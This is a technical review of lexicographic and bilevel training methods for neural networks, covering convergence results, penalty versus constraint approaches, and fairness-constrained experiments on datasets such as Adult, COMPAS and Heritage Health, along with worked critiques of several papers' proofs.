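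Gong and colleagues proved that if the method converges to a point, and the Hessian has constant rank in a neighbourhood of that point, then the point satisfies this condition. The rank condition fails where two branches of the solution set cross, as they do at the origin for the two-weight network with label 0.

They also bounded how fast the method converges. After training for a time t, the smallest squared length reached so far is at most of order 1/t for the primary gradient and at most of order 1/√t for v. Halving the bound for v therefore takes four times as long. These results assume infinitely small steps and exact gradients. They guarantee only a stationary point, so the method may end at a local minimum of the primary loss and improve the second loss only there.

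### Why a fixed penalty can miss the solution

When both losses are convex and mild conditions hold, every constraint has a penalty weight that gives the same solution. Neural networks rarely have convex losses. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example in which no fixed weight works.

In a simplified version, the two losses are cos x and sin x, with x between 0° and 90°. The developer wants the lowest value of cos x for which sin x is at most 0.6. This is 0.8, at x ≈ 37°. A penalty method minimises cos x + c·sin x, but this function is concave for every positive weight c, so its minimum is at an end of the range. If c is below 1, the minimum is at 90°, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0°, where sin x is 0 but cos x is 1, which is higher than necessary. Even c =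 0.75, the weight that constrained optimisation theory assigns to this solution, fails, because at 37° the penalised loss is 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 1.25, its highest value in the range.

Whether a penalty works can depend on the scale of the losses. Gong and colleagues consider minimising |w − 1|^α subject to |w|^α ≤ b^α, where b is between 0 and 1. The solution is w = b for every positive α. With b = 1/4 and α = 2, minimising the penalised loss with a penalty weight of 3 gives this solution. With α = 1/2, w = 1/4 is a local maximum of the corresponding penalised loss, so gradient descent moves away from it.

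These examples concern compromises between the two extremes. At the lexicographic extreme, adding a very small multiple of L₂ to the first loss would give nearly the right answer if training could find the global minimum. The main practical obstacle there is that training moves slowly along flat directions.

### Fairness on the Adult income data

Adult, which Han and colleagues also used, is one of the most common datasets in fairness research. Its 48,842 census records list 14 attributes for each person, such as age, education and occupation. The task is to predict whether a person's annual income exceeds $50,000. About 76% earn less than that, so a model that predicts the lower income for everyone is about 76% accurate and has a demographic parity gap of zero.

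Gong and colleagues trained on a random sample of 5,000 people, with gender as the protected attribute. The primary loss was the usual classification loss, and the secondary loss was the squared covariance between the model's prediction and gender. If one gender makes up a share p of the sample, this covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' average predictions, so minimising its square reduces the demographic parity gap in average scores.

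The researchers first solved the lexicographic problem, then raised the permitted training loss in equal steps and minimised the fairness loss at each level. This produced a trade-off curve that starts at the lexicographic solution. Every other point on the curve accepts a higher training loss in exchange for a smaller fairness gap, so only the lexicographic solution shows how much fairness can improve without raising the training loss.

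For comparison, they ran a penalty method with 20 different weights, which found a separate set of solutions with a worse trade-off. The better curve is concave, as in the cosine example, so its points are local maxima of the penalised loss and minimising that loss doesn't lead to them. They found similar curves when they traded classification loss against the sparsity of a language model's internal features.

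### Weight size and unlabelled images

In other experiments, Gong and colleagues used the lexicographic method alone. In one, they fine-tuned pretrained image classifiers to recognise types of flower or models of car, with the sum of the squared weights as the secondary loss. They compared the method with ordinary training and with four fixed penalties on the weights. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

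| Data and network | No penalty | Worst penalty | Best penalty | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, AlphaNet-A0 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 97.7 | 97.6 |
| Flowers, EfficientNet-B0 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| Cars, AlphaNet-A0 | 91.6 | 90.6 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| Cars, EfficientNet-B0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 91.0 |

A penalty raised test accuracy on the flowers but lowered it on the cars. A developer using penalties would have to train several networks for each task to find this out, whereas the lexicographic method came within 0.1 points of the best result every time without tuning. These results support using it instead of tuning a penalty, but they do not show how small the weights became. Because cross-entropy has no exact minimum, the method serves here to keep the secondary loss from slowing the decrease in the primary one.

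The semi-supervised experiments are closer to the original idea of choosing among perfect fits. The network trained on a small number of labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The primary loss was the classification error on the labelled images. The secondary loss measured how much the prediction for an unlabelled image changed when the image was randomly distorted, for example by rotation. The usual method, UDA, adds the two losses with a weight that changes on a fixed schedule during training.

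| Data | Labelled images | UDA, test accuracy (%) | Lexicographic, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 100 | 75.28 ± 2.39 | 77.61 ± 1.83 |
| CIFAR10 | 250 | 91.18 ± 1.08 | 91.86 ± 0.85 |
| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 94.56 ± 0.21 | 94.53 ± 0.15 |
| CIFAR100 | 1,000 | 54.85 ± 0.83 | 56.91 ± 0.78 |
| CIFAR100 | 2,500 | 66.37 ± 0.28 | 67.06 ± 0.26 |
| CIFAR100 | 10,000 | 67.42 ± 0.22 | 67.57 ± 0.14 |

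The network does not have to match any labels on the unlabelled images, so this secondary loss can distinguish between networks that fit the labelled images equally well. The gains were largest with few labels, when the labelled images constrain the network least. For CIFAR10 with 100 labels, the gain of 2.3 points is about as large as the variation between the five runs, so the clearest evidence is the 2.1-point gain on CIFAR100 with 1,000 labels.

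### Guarantees when the primary loss is convex

Jiang, Abolfazli and colleagues (2023), in *A Conditional Gradient-based Method for Simple Bilevel Optimization with Convex Lower-level Problem*, proved stronger results for a convex primary loss. Their method starts from weights w₀ that nearly minimise L₁. At each later point w it replaces the unknown solution set with a region it can compute, consisting of all allowed weights s for which

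∇L₁(w) · (s − w) ≤ L₁(w₀) − L₁(w)

The tangent to a convex function never passes above its graph, so this region always contains every minimiser of L₁. The method finds the point in the region that minimises a linear approximation of L₂, then moves part of the way towards it. If L₁ is not convex, the tangent can pass above the graph, and the region may then exclude minimisers of L₁.

The number of steps grows in proportion to 1/ε if the secondary loss is also convex and to 1/ε² if it is not, where ε is the permitted error in both losses. *Projection-Free Methods for Stochastic Simple Bilevel Optimization with Convex Lower-level Problem* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to gradients estimated from random samples. Because sampling noise can shift the boundary of the region and cut off true solutions, the extended method moves the boundary outwards. It needs roughly 1/ε²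 samples when both losses are convex and 1/ε³ when only the primary loss is.

Jiang and colleagues tested their method on 2,000 training and 1,000 test records from Adult, with logistic regression as the model and sex as the protected attribute. They tuned all the competing methods, including the dynamic barrier method, to reach a similar primary loss. Their method reached a smaller covariance and more equal rates of positive predictions, with similar test accuracy. The comparison is fair only if the primary losses are similar, because weights slightly outside the solution set can have a secondary loss below the lexicographic optimum. A method can therefore appear better only because it has not finished minimising the primary loss.

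### Noisy gradients near the minimum

Neural network training usually relies on gradients estimated from small batches of examples. This is a problem for the dynamic barrier because computing λ involves dividing by the squared length of the primary gradient. *On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization* (2025), which analyses a version with finite steps, explains that λ grows without limit near a primary minimum if the two gradients still conflict there. The product λ∇L₁ stays bounded when the gradients are exact, but may not when they are noisy.

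In the second step worked by hand, the true primary gradient was (0.02, 0). If a batch gives the estimate (−0.02, 0) instead, ∇L₁ · ∇L₂ becomes +0.02 and λ falls from 51 to 0. The direction is then (−1, 1) instead of (0.02, 1), so the step moves x away from the minimum at the full rate set by ∇L₂. An error of 0.04 in the estimate therefore changes the direction by more than 1.

Ahmadi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamic Barrier Perturbed Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization*, stabilise the weight by adding a small number γ to the denominator:

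λ = max(β − (∇L₁ · ∇L₂)/(‖∇L₁‖² + γ), 0)

With γ = 0.01, the weight in the second step falls from 51 to about 2.9, which makes it far less sensitive to noise. But this γ also biases the solution towards the secondary loss. In the example, x now settles at 0.1 instead of 0, because λ is 5 there and the two forces on x cancel. The primary loss stays at 0.01. The theory therefore requires a smaller γ for longer training runs.

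The guarantee for this version needs a "rare-visit" assumption, which limits how often training enters the region where the primary gradient is small and the two gradients conflict. When the algorithm detects this region, it sets λ to zero and follows the secondary gradient alone, which should push the weights out again. The assumption is easy to satisfy if the conflict disappears near the primary minimum, but hard to satisfy in the example above, where the gradients conflict all the way to the minimum.

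They also give a second version, which bounds λ and does not need the assumption, and a third, which reuses earlier gradient estimates to reduce noise. The table shows how many gradient samples each version needs to reduce the squared lengths of ∇L₁ and v to order ε.

| Version | Main extra assumption | Samples for secondary loss | Samples for primary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed denominator | Visits to the conflict region are rare (best case) | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁶ |
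| Bounded weight | None | 1/ε⁸ | 1/ε¹⁰ |
| Bounded weight, reduced noise | Gradients are smooth on average | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁸ |

In the bounded-weight version, halving ε multiplies the number of primary samples by about 1,000. A later paper, *Stochastic Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (2026), improves the rates without the rare-visit assumption.

Ahmadi and colleagues tested their methods on unlearning, which means removing particular information from a trained language model. The primary loss rewarded forgetting that information, and the secondary loss rewarded good performance on the remaining data. On two standard benchmarks, all three versions reduced the squared lengths of ∇L₁ and v with fewer samples than a method that uses large or full batches, and the version with the perturbed denominator was the fastest. These squared lengths measure how close training is to a stationary point, not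 how much the model has forgotten.

### When the solution set has separate pieces

In the limit of small steps, the dynamic barrier method never increases the primary loss. If the solution set has several separate pieces, the method can therefore search only the piece it reaches first. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) instead combines both losses in a single sum, L₁ + u(k)L₂, where the coefficient u(k) shrinks towards zero as the step number k grows. Early in training, the secondary loss can still pull the network's weights over a barrier in the primary loss.

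Their test problem has two variables, with

L₁ = (x₂² − 1)² and L₂ = (x₁ − 1)² + (x₂ − 2)²

The primary loss is zero on two separate lines, x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1. L₂ is lowest at (1, 1) on the upper line, where it equals 1, and at (1, −1) on the lower line, where it equals 9. The dynamic barrier method would end on the lower line from any starting point with a negative x₂, because the primary loss would have to rise for it to cross to the upper line.

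Penlington and colleagues ran their method from 10,000 random starting points with three schedules for the weight:

| Weight at step k | Starts that reached (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| 1.1^(−k) | 2.5% |
| 1/(1 + 0.1k) | 73.5% |
| (k + 1)^(−1/4) | 100% |

The weights in the top row add up to only 10 over infinitely many steps. Once the variables are on one of the lines, only L₂ can move them along it, so this finite sum limits the total distance they can cover. In the other two rows the sum grows without limit, so the variables always have time to reach the best point on their line. Those two rows differ only in which line the variables end up on. While the weight is above about 0.30, the combined loss has a single stationary point, which is close to the upper line. The weight falls below this value at step 24 in the middle row and at step 121 in the bottom row, so only the slowest schedule gave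 the variables enough time to cross to the upper line from every starting point.

The method provably converges to stationary points of the primary loss, but it is not guaranteed in general to find the best piece of the solution set. In a simulated traffic jam, a self-driving car had to follow five rules ranked by importance. In 13 of 15 variants, minimising the violations together gave better plans than dealing with the rules one at a time.

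### Interpretability as the second loss

*MoRE-LLM* (Koebler, Thon and Buettner, 2025) uses the dynamic barrier method to make a classifier easier to understand. The model combines a neural network with a set of readable rules, such as one that predicts diabetes from age, blood sugar and body mass. A second network, the gate, sets the weight given to the rule's prediction for each person. The secondary loss is the negative logarithm of that weight, so minimising it makes the model use the rules as much as possible. During training, a large language model corrects rules that conflict with general knowledge and deletes poor ones.

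This is optimisation within a tolerance, since the constraint allows the training loss to rise up to 10% above the original network's. The table compares the original network with the full method on test data.

| Data | Accuracy, network alone | Accuracy, with rules | People assigned to rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85% | 84% | 13% |
| German credit | 75% | 69% | 12% |
| Diabetes | 77% | 76% | 14% |

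On Adult, the rules therefore explain about one prediction in eight, and accuracy fell by one percentage point. On the German credit data, the test loss rose only from 0.54 to 0.56, within the 10% allowance, but accuracy fell by six points. A small change in the loss does not guarantee a small change in accuracy, so a developer who cares about accuracy has to check it directly.

### Constraints and penalties in practice

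Ramirez and colleagues point out that a constraint is easier to specify than a penalty weight because it has the same units as the quantity it limits. A developer can ask for a network in which half the weights are zero, but cannot know in advance which penalty will produce it. In their example, finding a suitable penalty took five more training runs after the first two. In another example, they required a classifier to assign 70% of cases to one class. Penalty weights below 2 failed to meet the requirement, and weights above 2 made the classifier put every case in that class. Only a weight of 2 gave a reasonable result, with 76% of cases in the class.

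They recommend the Lagrangian method, which raises the weight during training while the model violates the constraint and lowers it while the model satisfies the constraint by a margin. This met the 70% requirement for a wide range of settings. However, the simplest version fails on the cosine example, which they solved with a modified version. Gong and colleagues had warned of this failure: when the solution is not a minimum of the weighted sum, training moves away from it even with the correct weight. The lexicographic problem is harder for the Lagrangian method, because the weight on the primary loss may have to grow without limit. The updates slow down as the violation shrinks, so they can stall before the primary loss reaches its minimum.

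Constraints don't solve every problem that penalties have. The developer must still choose a constraint level, and one that is too strict may be impossible to meet. A model that satisfies a constraint on its training data often violates it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to adjust the weight using examples that the network does not train on.

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, built a software toolkit and compared several methods on US census data. The main task was to predict whether a person in Oklahoma earns more than $50,000, with a constraint that limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people. The table gives test results averaged over ten runs. Independence measures differences between groups in the rate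 of positive predictions, as demographic parity does. Separation measures the same differences among people with the same true outcome. Lower values are better in every column.

| Method | Error | Independence | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.9% | 0.098 | 0.155 |
| Fairness penalty | 21.1% | 0.091 | 0.141 |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 22.3% | 0.083 | 0.108 |
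| Stochastic ghost | 23.9% | 0.086 | 0.123 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 24.4% | 0.058 | 0.114 |

The methods that reduced separation most also made more errors. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian method gave the best compromise, reducing separation by about 30% while increasing error by 1.4 percentage points. That increase is smaller than the standard deviation across runs of ordinary training, which was 1.9 points.

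We can learn little from these results about choosing among perfect fits, because ordinary training left an error of 18.6% on the training data. The network had two small hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units. The fairness constraint also applied to the training data.

A further test used data on people in Virginia, divided into five groups by marital status. A penalty performed about as well as the constrained methods once the researchers had tuned it, but it was more sensitive to its settings. It met every constraint on the training data but eventually violated the constraint for divorced people on the test data. Kliachkin and colleagues found no existing algorithm with a convergence guarantee for the general problem, where both the loss and the constraints are non-convex, have corners, and are estimated from random samples.

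## Two proofs that a wide network can be accurate and fair at once

Although fairness-constrained training has no known convergence guarantee in general, two papers offer guarantees for overparameterised networks. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints*, by Chen, Wang and Kolar (2020), relies on a network so wide that its training problem is almost convex. *Fair Bilevel Neural Network (FairBiNN)*, by Yazdani-Jahromi, Rajabi and colleagues (2024), trains one part of a network for accuracy and another for fairness. The first paper's guarantee covers some constraints but not the fairness constraint in its experiment, and the FairBiNN proof contains errors that invalidate its conclusion. The experiments in both papers provide evidence independent of the proofs, and some of their results are good.

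### How width makes the constrained problem easier

Chen and colleagues minimise a task loss subject to limits on averages over chosen groups of people. In their experiment, a model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Let M_B and M_W be the shares of black and white reoffenders who the model wrongly predicts will not reoffend. Equality of opportunity requires M_B = M_W, which can be written as two constraints, M_B − M_W ≤ 0 and M_W − M_B ≤ 0.

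The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units:

f(x; w) = (1/√m) Σ bᵢ ReLU(aᵢ · x)

Each bᵢ is set to 1 or −1 at random and never changes, so training adjusts only the incoming weights aᵢ. If a step takes these weights further than a distance D from their starting point, the algorithm, called projected gradient descent, moves them back to the nearest point within that distance.

As long as a ReLU unit stays switched on or off for a given input, its output is linear in its weights. If the weights of a very wide network move by at most D in total, most units' weights barely change, so few units switch. The mean squared difference between the network's output and that of a linear model is then at most of order D³/√m, where m is the network's width. A convex loss applied to a linear model is convex in the weights. The real network's loss is generally not convex, even near a perfect fit, but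 here it is close to a convex function. Results about convex problems therefore carry over, with an error that shrinks as the network widens. The proof uses the extra parameters to make training tractable and does not use them to choose among equally good solutions.

The proof also assumes that the inputs have length at most 1 and do not cluster near any plane through the origin. The data in the experiment violate the second assumption because they include yes/no columns, in which many people have an exact zero.

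### The main bound

The algorithm is a version of the Lagrangian method from the last section. Each constraint has an adjustable penalty coefficient, called a multiplier, which cannot exceed κ. The algorithm updates the network's weights by gradient descent on the task loss plus the sum of the constraints, each multiplied by its multiplier.

The share of missed cases jumps when a score crosses the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient cannot guide the weight updates. These updates therefore use a surrogate for each term, a convex function that is never smaller than the original. The multiplier updates still use the true shares.

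After T steps, the bounds are as follows, leaving out constants:

average task loss − best task loss ≤ κD^(3/2)/√T + κD^(5/2)/m^(1/4)

constraint violation ≤ D^(3/2)/√T + D²/κ + D^(5/2)/m^(1/4)

The best task loss is the lowest that any network within distance D can reach while satisfying the surrogate constraints. The developer can shrink the term D²/κ only by raising the cap κ. Doubling κ halves the term, but the developer then needs four times as many steps and 16 times as many hidden units to keep the same bound on the task loss.

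In the experiment, D is 10, κ is 1 and m is 201, so D²/κ is 100 and the width term in the violation bound is about 84. Two shares can never differ by more than 1. Unless the missing constants are tiny, the theorem does not explain the experimental results.

The bounds apply to the average behaviour of the T networks that training passes through. To obtain a classifier that behaves this way, the developer picks one of the T networks at random for each prediction. Chen and colleagues need the random choice because, in a non-convex problem, a single network that satisfies both bounds may not exist.

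### Surrogate constraints that no network satisfies

The usefulness of the bound on the task loss depends on which networks it uses for comparison. A surrogate is never smaller than the quantity it replaces, so the surrogate constraints are stricter than the true ones and fewer networks satisfy them. Chen and colleagues reverse this relationship and wrongly conclude that the bound uses a larger set of networks for comparison.

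For equality of opportunity, the comparison set is empty. Suppose a reoffender has the score y, and the model misses them if y is negative. The surrogate for a miss is max(0, 1 − y), and the surrogate for minus a miss is max(−1, y). Their sum is at least 1 at any score. Each of the two groups therefore contributes at least 1 to the sum of the two surrogate constraints, so the constraints cannot both be at most 0. For example, a network that gives every reoffender a score of 1 misses nobody in either group, yet each surrogate constraint has the value 0 + 1 = 1.

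The theorem therefore gives no information about accuracy under this constraint. The usual derivation of the violation bound also needs at least one network that satisfies the surrogate constraints. Other surrogates would help very little, because a convex function that equals −1 at some negative score and is at least 0 at a score of 0 must be above 0 at every positive score. So both constraints can hold only for networks that catch every reoffender in the data or miss them all.

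One-sided constraints avoid the problem. For example, a developer could require the model to miss at most 30% of reoffenders in each group. The surrogate version requires max(0, 1 − y) to average at most 0.3, which any network satisfies if it gives reoffenders high enough scores.

### Recall that swings between two groups

The experiment uses COMPAS, a dataset from the news organisation ProPublica on defendants in Broward County, Florida. Chen and colleagues removed incomplete records, which left 6,172 people, and trained on 70% of them. They compared an unconstrained network with several classifiers from a single constrained training run. Recall is the share of reoffenders that the model correctly identifies, so the gap in recall is the equality of opportunity gap. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

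| Classifier | Training accuracy | Training gap | Test accuracy | Test recall, black | Test recall, white | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 74.4 | 19.5 | 65.6 | 50.0 | 28.9 | 21.1 |
| Last network | 75.1 | 25.7 | 67.2 | 66.1 | 36.8 | 29.3 |
| Network with the lowest loss | 76.0 | 7.8 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 40.2 | 15.1 |
| Random choice among all saved networks | 72.3 | 2.1 | 63.4 | 46.3 | 41.0 | 5.3 |
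| Random choice between two networks | 75.2 | 0.2 | 66.0 | 48.8 | 41.4 | 7.4 |

Choosing at random between two networks reduced the test gap by about two thirds. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points, well within the sampling error of about one point for a test set of this size. The gap was much smaller on the training data, where the constraint applied, than on the test data. The training gap could change only because the networks misclassified about a quarter of the training examples.

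During the constrained run, recall for the two groups kept swinging up and down. Equal recall consists of two opposing constraints, each with its own multiplier. When the network misses more white reoffenders, the multiplier for that constraint grows until it pushes the weights too far the other way, and then the other multiplier grows. Chen and colleagues take the swings as a sign that no single network can satisfy both constraints. However, gradient methods with multipliers can also circle a solution that exists, so the swings are weak evidence that there is none.

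Choosing at random between equally accurate networks can cancel out gaps that favour different groups. Suppose one network has a recall of 70% for black defendants and 40% for white defendants, and an equally accurate network has the reverse. Tossing a coin to choose between them for each prediction gives an expected recall of 55% for both groups and leaves the expected accuracy unchanged. If the gaps are 20 points in one direction and 10 in the other, using the network with the larger gap a third of the time balances them. With J constraints, a mixture of at most J + 1 networks is enough.

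Chen and colleagues suggest that overparameterised networks suit this method because they can represent many accurate models that behave differently. For example, the last network in the table and the one with the lowest loss differ by less than a point in training accuracy, but their training recall for black defendants is 71.7% and 61.5% respectively. However, mixing works with any two models that have similar accuracy and opposite gaps, including linear ones, so it does not require a wide network.

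Under this method, two defendants with identical records can receive different predictions by chance, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge conflicts with the principle of treating similar people alike. Equal recall also constrains predictions only for people who did reoffend, so it does not limit the difference between the groups in false alarms. This matters here because a positive prediction is bad for the defendant.

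### Separate parameters for accuracy and fairness

FairBiNN splits the network's weights into an accuracy block, p, and a fairness block, s. In the main experiments, the fairness block consists of one or more layers shortly before the output, and the accuracy block is the rest of the network. If f is the task loss and φ is the demographic parity gap in average scores, each round of training has two steps:

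1. On a random batch of examples, update the accuracy block: p ← p − η_p ∇_p f(p, s).
2. On another random batch, update the fairness block: s ← s − η_s ∇_s φ(p, s).

A penalty method with the same network would instead update both blocks by gradient descent on f + λφ. The two methods take about the same time. On Adult, a pass through the data took 0.62 seconds with FairBiNN and 0.60 with the penalty method.

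Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues describe the training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and takes the follower's best reply into account. The accuracy block is the leader, but the accuracy step above treats the fairness block as fixed. To account for the fairness block's response, the step would need an extra term in its gradient. The paper mentions such a calculation in its text, but its printed algorithm leaves it out.

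They claim that the solution is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other setting of the weights improves one loss without worsening the other. They also claim that its task loss is no higher than that of the penalty method.

### Where the FairBiNN proof fails

An example with one weight in each block is enough to test both claims:

f = p² + 3(s − 1)² and φ = s² + 3(p − 1)²

The task loss is lowest at p = 0 for any fixed s, and the fairness loss is lowest at s = 0 for any fixed p, so alternating steps end at (0, 0), where both losses are 3. A true leader would end there too, because the follower's best reply is always s = 0. The penalty method with λ = 1 ends at (3/4, 3/4), where both losses are 0.75, so the alternating solution is not Pareto optimal.

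The proof has several errors. It assumes that the task loss is strictly convex in the accuracy block near its optimum, which means the loss has at most one minimum there. Theorem 3.9, which compares the method with a penalty, also assumes that the accuracy block is overparameterised and has many equally good settings. The two assumptions contradict each other if these settings form a continuous set, as they do even in the three-weight model.

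According to Theorem 3.6, a change that does not increase the fairness loss does not increase the task loss either. The proof relies on Lipschitz continuity, meaning that a small change in the weights causes at most a proportionally small change in the output. This limits the size of the change in the task loss but not its sign. The proof derives the bound "new loss ≤ old loss + small amount" and then drops the small amount. In the example, moving from (0, 1) to (0, 0.9) reduces the fairness loss φ from 4 to 3.81 but raises the task loss f from 0 to 0.03. Many such steps raise f to 3. If the theorem were true, improving fairness could never reduce accuracy, but it does in the paper's own experiments.

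According to Theorem 3.7, one small gradient step takes the fairness block to the unique minimum of the fairness loss, but the proof shows only that the step lowers this loss. For example, with p = 0 and a step size of 0.1, one step moves s from 1 to 0.8, while the minimum is at 0. The claim of Pareto optimality depends on Theorem 3.7 and one other theorem.

Theorem 3.9 then compares the bilevel solution B with the penalty solution L through this chain:

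f(B) ≤ f(B) + λφ(B) − λφ(L) ≤ f(L) + λφ(L) − λφ(L) = f(L)

The left-hand inequality requires φ(L) ≤ φ(B). The paper justifies this by describing L as the minimiser of the fairness loss, but L minimises the sum of the two losses. The next inequality requires the sum at B to be no greater than the sum at L, but the reverse holds because L minimises the sum. With the numbers from the example, the chain becomes 3 ≤ 5.25 ≤ 0.75, and its second inequality is false.

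Overparameterisation does not repair the argument. Theorem 3.9 uses it only for the claim that, for a fixed fairness block, many settings of the accuracy block share the lowest task loss. We can make this true in the example by giving the accuracy block an extra weight that affects neither loss. That block then has a line of equally good settings, and all the numbers in the example stay the same.

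The version published at NeurIPS 2024 contains the same chain of inequalities. Theorem 3.9 states only that the task loss "may be better", but the abstract of *Fair Bilevel Neural Network (FairBiNN)* on the conference site presents the comparison as a result of the theoretical analysis.

The correct inequality has a useful consequence. If L is the exact minimiser of the sum, then

f(L) + λφ(L) ≤ f(B) + λφ(B)

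Any model with a lower task loss than L must therefore have a larger fairness gap. On the data used to compute the two losses, no method can beat an exactly minimised penalty on both at once.

### The claim that does hold

A weaker statement is true. Suppose the accuracy block can reach the lowest task loss possible for the whole network whatever the fairness block does, and that training finds such a setting. Then f(B) is the lowest possible value, so it cannot exceed f(L). This implies nothing about fairness, because a network trained for accuracy alone satisfies the same inequality if it reaches its minimum.

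The condition can also fail. In the earlier example, two people in the training data come from different groups and have the answers 1 and 0. The accuracy block produces p₁ and p₂, and the fairness block multiplies both by s. For any s other than 0, the accuracy block can fit both answers exactly with p₁ = 1/s and p₂ = 0. The fairness step then makes s smaller, and the accuracy step makes p₁ larger to compensate.

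If the accuracy block always keeps up, the outputs stay at 1 and 0 and the gap never changes. If s reaches 0, both outputs are 0 and the gap closes, but the mean squared error is 1/2. Giving both people 1/2 would also close the gap, with an error of only 1/4. The outcome depends on which block moves faster, but neither outcome improves fairness on the training data without losing accuracy.

### Results on Adult and Heritage Health

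Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues tested the method on Adult, with gender as the protected attribute, and on Heritage Health, which has records of about 51,000 patients. The Heritage Health task is to predict an index of ten-year mortality risk, and the protected attribute is age, divided into nine groups. With more than two groups, the parity gap is the largest difference between any two of them.

On Adult, the task loss after 200 passes through the data was about 0.23 with FairBiNN and 0.26 with a penalty in the same architecture. A lower task loss could mean that the model had a larger fairness gap, so it is more informative to vary the strength of both methods and compare their accuracy at the same gap. FairBiNN was more accurate at any given gap on both Adult and Heritage Health. The difference was small on Adult, since the accuracies of both methods lay between roughly 81.5% and 83.5%.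 It was larger on Heritage Health because the penalty method lost accuracy quickly as the gap closed.

They control the trade-off with a parameter, η, which sets the strength of the fairness updates:

| Data | η | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1,000 | 82.9% | 0.012 |
| Heritage Health | 700 | 80.2% | 0.23 |

The Adult result is good, since the accuracy is well above the 76% achieved by predicting the lower income for everyone. On Heritage Health, a gap of 23 percentage points between age groups remains. On both datasets, raising η reduced both the gap and the accuracy, with diminishing returns for fairness.

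The experiments are still evidence that alternating updates can work better than a penalty in practice. No model can beat one that exactly minimises the penalised loss on both training losses, so the penalty runs may not have reached their minimum, or the ranking may have changed on new data. If alternating updates are easier to optimise, they are useful even without a theorem.

Two details make the size of the advantage uncertain. If training settles at a point, the gradient for each block is zero there regardless of the step sizes. The smooth effect of η therefore suggests either that training stopped before it settled or that η changed where it settled. The comparison with other fairness methods also uses the best trade-offs found during training, with accuracy averaged over five runs and the gap taken as the largest of the five. The paper describes a training set and a test set for each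 dataset but no third set for choosing among these trade-offs. If they were chosen using the test set, the results are somewhat optimistic.

Adding layers to the fairness block did not help consistently. One layer gave the best overall trade-off on Adult, and three gave the best on Heritage Health.

### A small parity gap with a large opportunity gap

FairBiNN minimises only the demographic parity gap, which can widen the other fairness gap. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues also applied FairBiNN to networks that classify people in a social graph. The table compares it with FairGAT, an earlier method for fair graph networks. All values are percentages or percentage points. Pokec-z and Pokec-n are regional samples from a Slovak social network. The NBA data cover about 400 basketball players. The task there is to predict whether a player's salary is above the median, and the protected attribute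 is nationality.

| Data | Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | FairGAT | 70.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Pokec-z | FairBiNN | 71.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Pokec-n | FairGAT | 70.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pokec-n | FairBiNN | 70.1 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| NBA | FairGAT | 71.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| NBA | FairBiNN | 77.1 | 0.3 | 12.8 |

On the NBA data, FairBiNN had the higher accuracy and the smaller parity gap, but its opportunity gap was about 18 times as large. A developer who checked only accuracy and demographic parity would miss the larger opportunity gap. On the CelebA photographs, replacing a linear fairness layer with a residual block, a group of layers with a shortcut around them, similarly reduced the average parity gap from 0.072 to 0.040 but raised the opportunity gap from 0.084 to 0.126. The change also made the predictions less precise.

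### Choosing how much weight each group gets

Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, also use two levels of optimisation, but they put fairness on the outer level. Let F_a(w) be the average loss for group a. A model is Pareto efficient for the groups if no other model lowers one group's loss without raising another's. Their framework, BADR, solves

minimise Fair(w_λ) over λ, where w_λ minimises Σ λ_a F_a(w)

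The weights λ_a are non-negative and sum to 1. The inner problem is to train a model for a given weighting of the groups, and the outer problem is to find the weighting whose model scores best on a chosen fairness measure.

Improving λ requires knowing how the trained model would change with the weighting, which FairBiNN's accuracy step leaves out. If H is the Hessian of the weighted loss, giving slightly more weight to group a moves the solution in the direction −H⁻¹∇F_a. Computing H⁻¹ takes a lot of computation, so BADR keeps an extra vector v that gradually approaches −H⁻¹∇Fair. The slope of the fairness measure with respect to λ_a is then ∇F_a · v. Each step updates w, v and λ together, so BADR never has to fully train a model for each weighting.

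Tanji and colleagues illustrate the weakness of ordinary fairness penalties with logistic regression on three samples of US employment data. As they varied the penalty's strength, the models moved away from the Pareto front, so both men and women could have had a lower loss. BADR avoids this problem but does not keep the overall loss at its minimum.

Suppose a model predicts a single number, w, for everyone. The losses are (w − 1)² for a group with 90% of the people and (w − 3)² for the rest. Ordinary training gives w = 1.2, with group losses of 0.04 and 3.24 and an overall loss of 0.36. Weighting the two groups equally gives w = 2, and both groups have a loss of 1. Both models are Pareto efficient, but equalising the losses nearly triples the overall loss.

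The convergence proof assumes the weighted loss is strongly convex, which means it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Then the average squared gradient of the fairness measure, adjusted for the limits on λ, shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T steps. The assumption also means each weighting has exactly one solution, so with two groups the search has only one free number, the weight of one group, however many parameters the model has.

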